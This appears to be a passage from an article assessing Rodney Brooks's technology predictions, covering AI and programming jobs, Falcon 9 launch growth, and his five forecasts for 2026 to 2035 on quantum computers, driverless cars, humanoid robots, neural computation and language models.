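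In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists. Those statements are about jobs, so a machine that proves theorems doesn't refute them. A mathematician also guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Still, a reader of those statements could have expected much less than happened over the next two years.

Brooks made several predictions about SpaceX's plans for Mars but none about Falcon 9, the rocket it was already flying. Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times by January 2026, growth that Brooks says surprised him. He was mostly responding to other people's wild promises, so he said little about subjects that had attracted none.

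### Five predictions for the decade to 2036

On 26 March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions, which cover the years 2026 to 2035:

- **Quantum computers:** the successful ones will imitate particular physical systems instead of running general programs.
- **Self-driving cars:** in the United States, success or failure will depend on Waymo and Zoox alone, and above all on how often people have to intervene.
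- **Humanoid robots:** the hands that companies can actually deploy will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking robots will be unsafe to stand near unless someone invents new mechanisms.
- **Neural computation:** researchers will try out artificial neurons much more sophisticated than today's, but no clear winner will emerge.
- **Language models:** useful ones will be able to show which data led to an answer, and companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep them "boxed in".

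This time Brooks's predictions include a separate entry on language models, and part of it has held up well so far. Programs that check a model's work have been very important in mathematics. But Brooks also wrote that more training doesn't necessarily make language models better, whereas constraining them does. The models of 2026 improved through both, so he may again be right about the systems around the network while underrating the network itself.

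These predictions are better than NET dates in one respect, because each describes the world at a fixed time and could be wrong in either direction. If a third company came to dominate driverless taxis in the United States by 2035, the second prediction would fail. "Pathetic" is harder to judge, though Brooks mentions skills that people have and robots haven't shown, such as grasping things they can't see and handling several small objects in one hand. He could turn those into a test, perhaps by asking a robot to find a key among the coins in a coat pocket, and say now how often it would have to succeed.
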